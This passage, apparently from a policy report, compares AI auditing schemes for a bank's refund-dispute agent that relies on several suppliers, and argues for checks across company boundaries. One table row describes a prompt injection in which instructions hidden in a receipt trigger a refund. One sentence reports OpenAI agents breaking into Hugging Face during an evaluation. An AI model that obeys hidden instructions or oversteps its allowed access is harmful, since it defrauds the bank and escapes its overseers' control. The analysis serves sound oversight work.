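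| Scheme | What it examines | Access | Who pays | How often | Suppliers' components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government testing | Mostly models | Agreed with each developer | Government | Around major releases | Rarely |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Models | The Commission can demand it | Commission, for its own evaluations | When the Commission decides | No |
| White House accord | Developers' controls on their models | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned |
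| *Frontier AI Auditing* (proposal) | Whole developers | Deep and non-public | Undecided | Periodically, after major events, and continuously | Only as far as they affect the developer |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Whole products | Usually the provider's own | Provider | Before sale and after substantial changes | Yes, through the provider's tests and documents |
| Singapore's programme | Products in use | Agreed for each project | Depends on the project | No fixed interval | Yes, if the test includes them |
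| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | One agent and its provider's controls | The running agent and the provider's records | Provider | Controls yearly, agent every three months | They run during the tests, but their owners face little scrutiny |

The last row matters most to the bank. When AIUC tests the dispute agent, all six components can take part, so the test could reveal a failure anywhere between the customer's message and the refund. But AIUC-1 requires much less of the suppliers. Under its vendor rule, the provider examines "foundation and upstream model providers" for their data handling, protection of personal information, security and legal compliance. That wording covers the model company and perhaps the filter company, but seems to leave out the search and payments companies. The rule also doesn't cover how often a supplier's component fails or whether the supplier announces changes. The SOC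 2 half doesn't fill the gap, because its auditor can leave the suppliers out of the audit.

Four failures from the dispute agent's chain show what this means in practice.

| Failure | Scheme most likely to reveal it | How it could still be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a receipt trigger a refund | AIUC-1, which tests hostile inputs | A fraudster uses a method the testers didn't try |
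| The model proposes dollars and the payments tool takes cents | A Singapore-style test of the whole application | The practice version of the tool handles units differently |
| The host switches to a rounded copy of the model | AIUC-1, at the next quarterly test | Answers get slightly worse, but the agent still passes |
| The agent mishandles 4% of disputes instead of 2% | None, unless the bank or provider asks for it | The tests contain too few ordinary disputes |

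Testing every three months is frequent compared with a yearly audit, but slow for a chain with five suppliers. At the average rate in the 189-endpoint study, a hosted model has about a 19% chance of changing between two quarterly tests. If all five suppliers' components changed that often, the chance of at least one changing would be about 66%. After a change, the agent would run in an untested configuration for an average of six or seven weeks until the next test. Quarterly tests therefore can't replace the provider's hourly and daily checks.

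The fourth failure is the one the provider's certificate is about, but every scheme in the table leaves it to someone else. The bank could close this gap at modest cost. AIUC-1 allows customer-defined risks, so the bank could insist that the provider list "wrong refund" as one and that the quarterly test include several hundred disputes in the bank's usual mix. The tester would then measure end-to-end reliability as well as look for faults.

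### Why start with models or companies?

Testing the models first makes sense because most agents rely on the same few, so fixing a fault in one model can improve thousands of products at once. At the earlier price of $50,000 for a full outside test, testing 1,000 products that share a model would cost $50 million, and many of the testers would find the same fault. There also aren't enough qualified testers to do this.

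Some of the worst dangers also arise before a product exists. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own evaluations. A thief could steal a model's weights, or a developer could ignore its staff's warnings, and no customer's chain would be involved. Only an audit of the developer would find these problems, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes auditing companies as well as their products.

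A model's developer can also fix faults that the bank's provider can only work around. If an audit leads the developer to make the model better at resisting hidden instructions, the change protects every agent built on that model, including those of small providers that could not afford a test.

These arguments support testing models and companies first, but they don't show that the results can replace testing the agent. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings. Someone testing a model has to guess which products companies will build on it, while someone testing the dispute agent knows what the agent is for, what it may do and which policy it must follow.

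*Frontier AI Auditing* warns auditors against "abstraction errors", such as testing one component alone and drawing conclusions about the whole system. It uses this argument to shift the focus of audits from models to companies. But the dispute agent's chain crosses six companies, and a perfect audit of each would still miss the mix-up between dollars and cents. By the same logic, somebody should also examine the connections between companies.

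AIUC recommends two layers of checks, neither of which would replace the other. In the first, suppliers would disclose more, announce changes and share the cost of pooled audits. In the second, each bank would assess its own configured product. Parts of the second layer already exist in AIUC-1's tests and Singapore's programme. The first is mostly missing for suppliers other than model developers. For example, a search or payments company can hold every certificate its customers ask for and still change its component without telling the dispute agent's provider.
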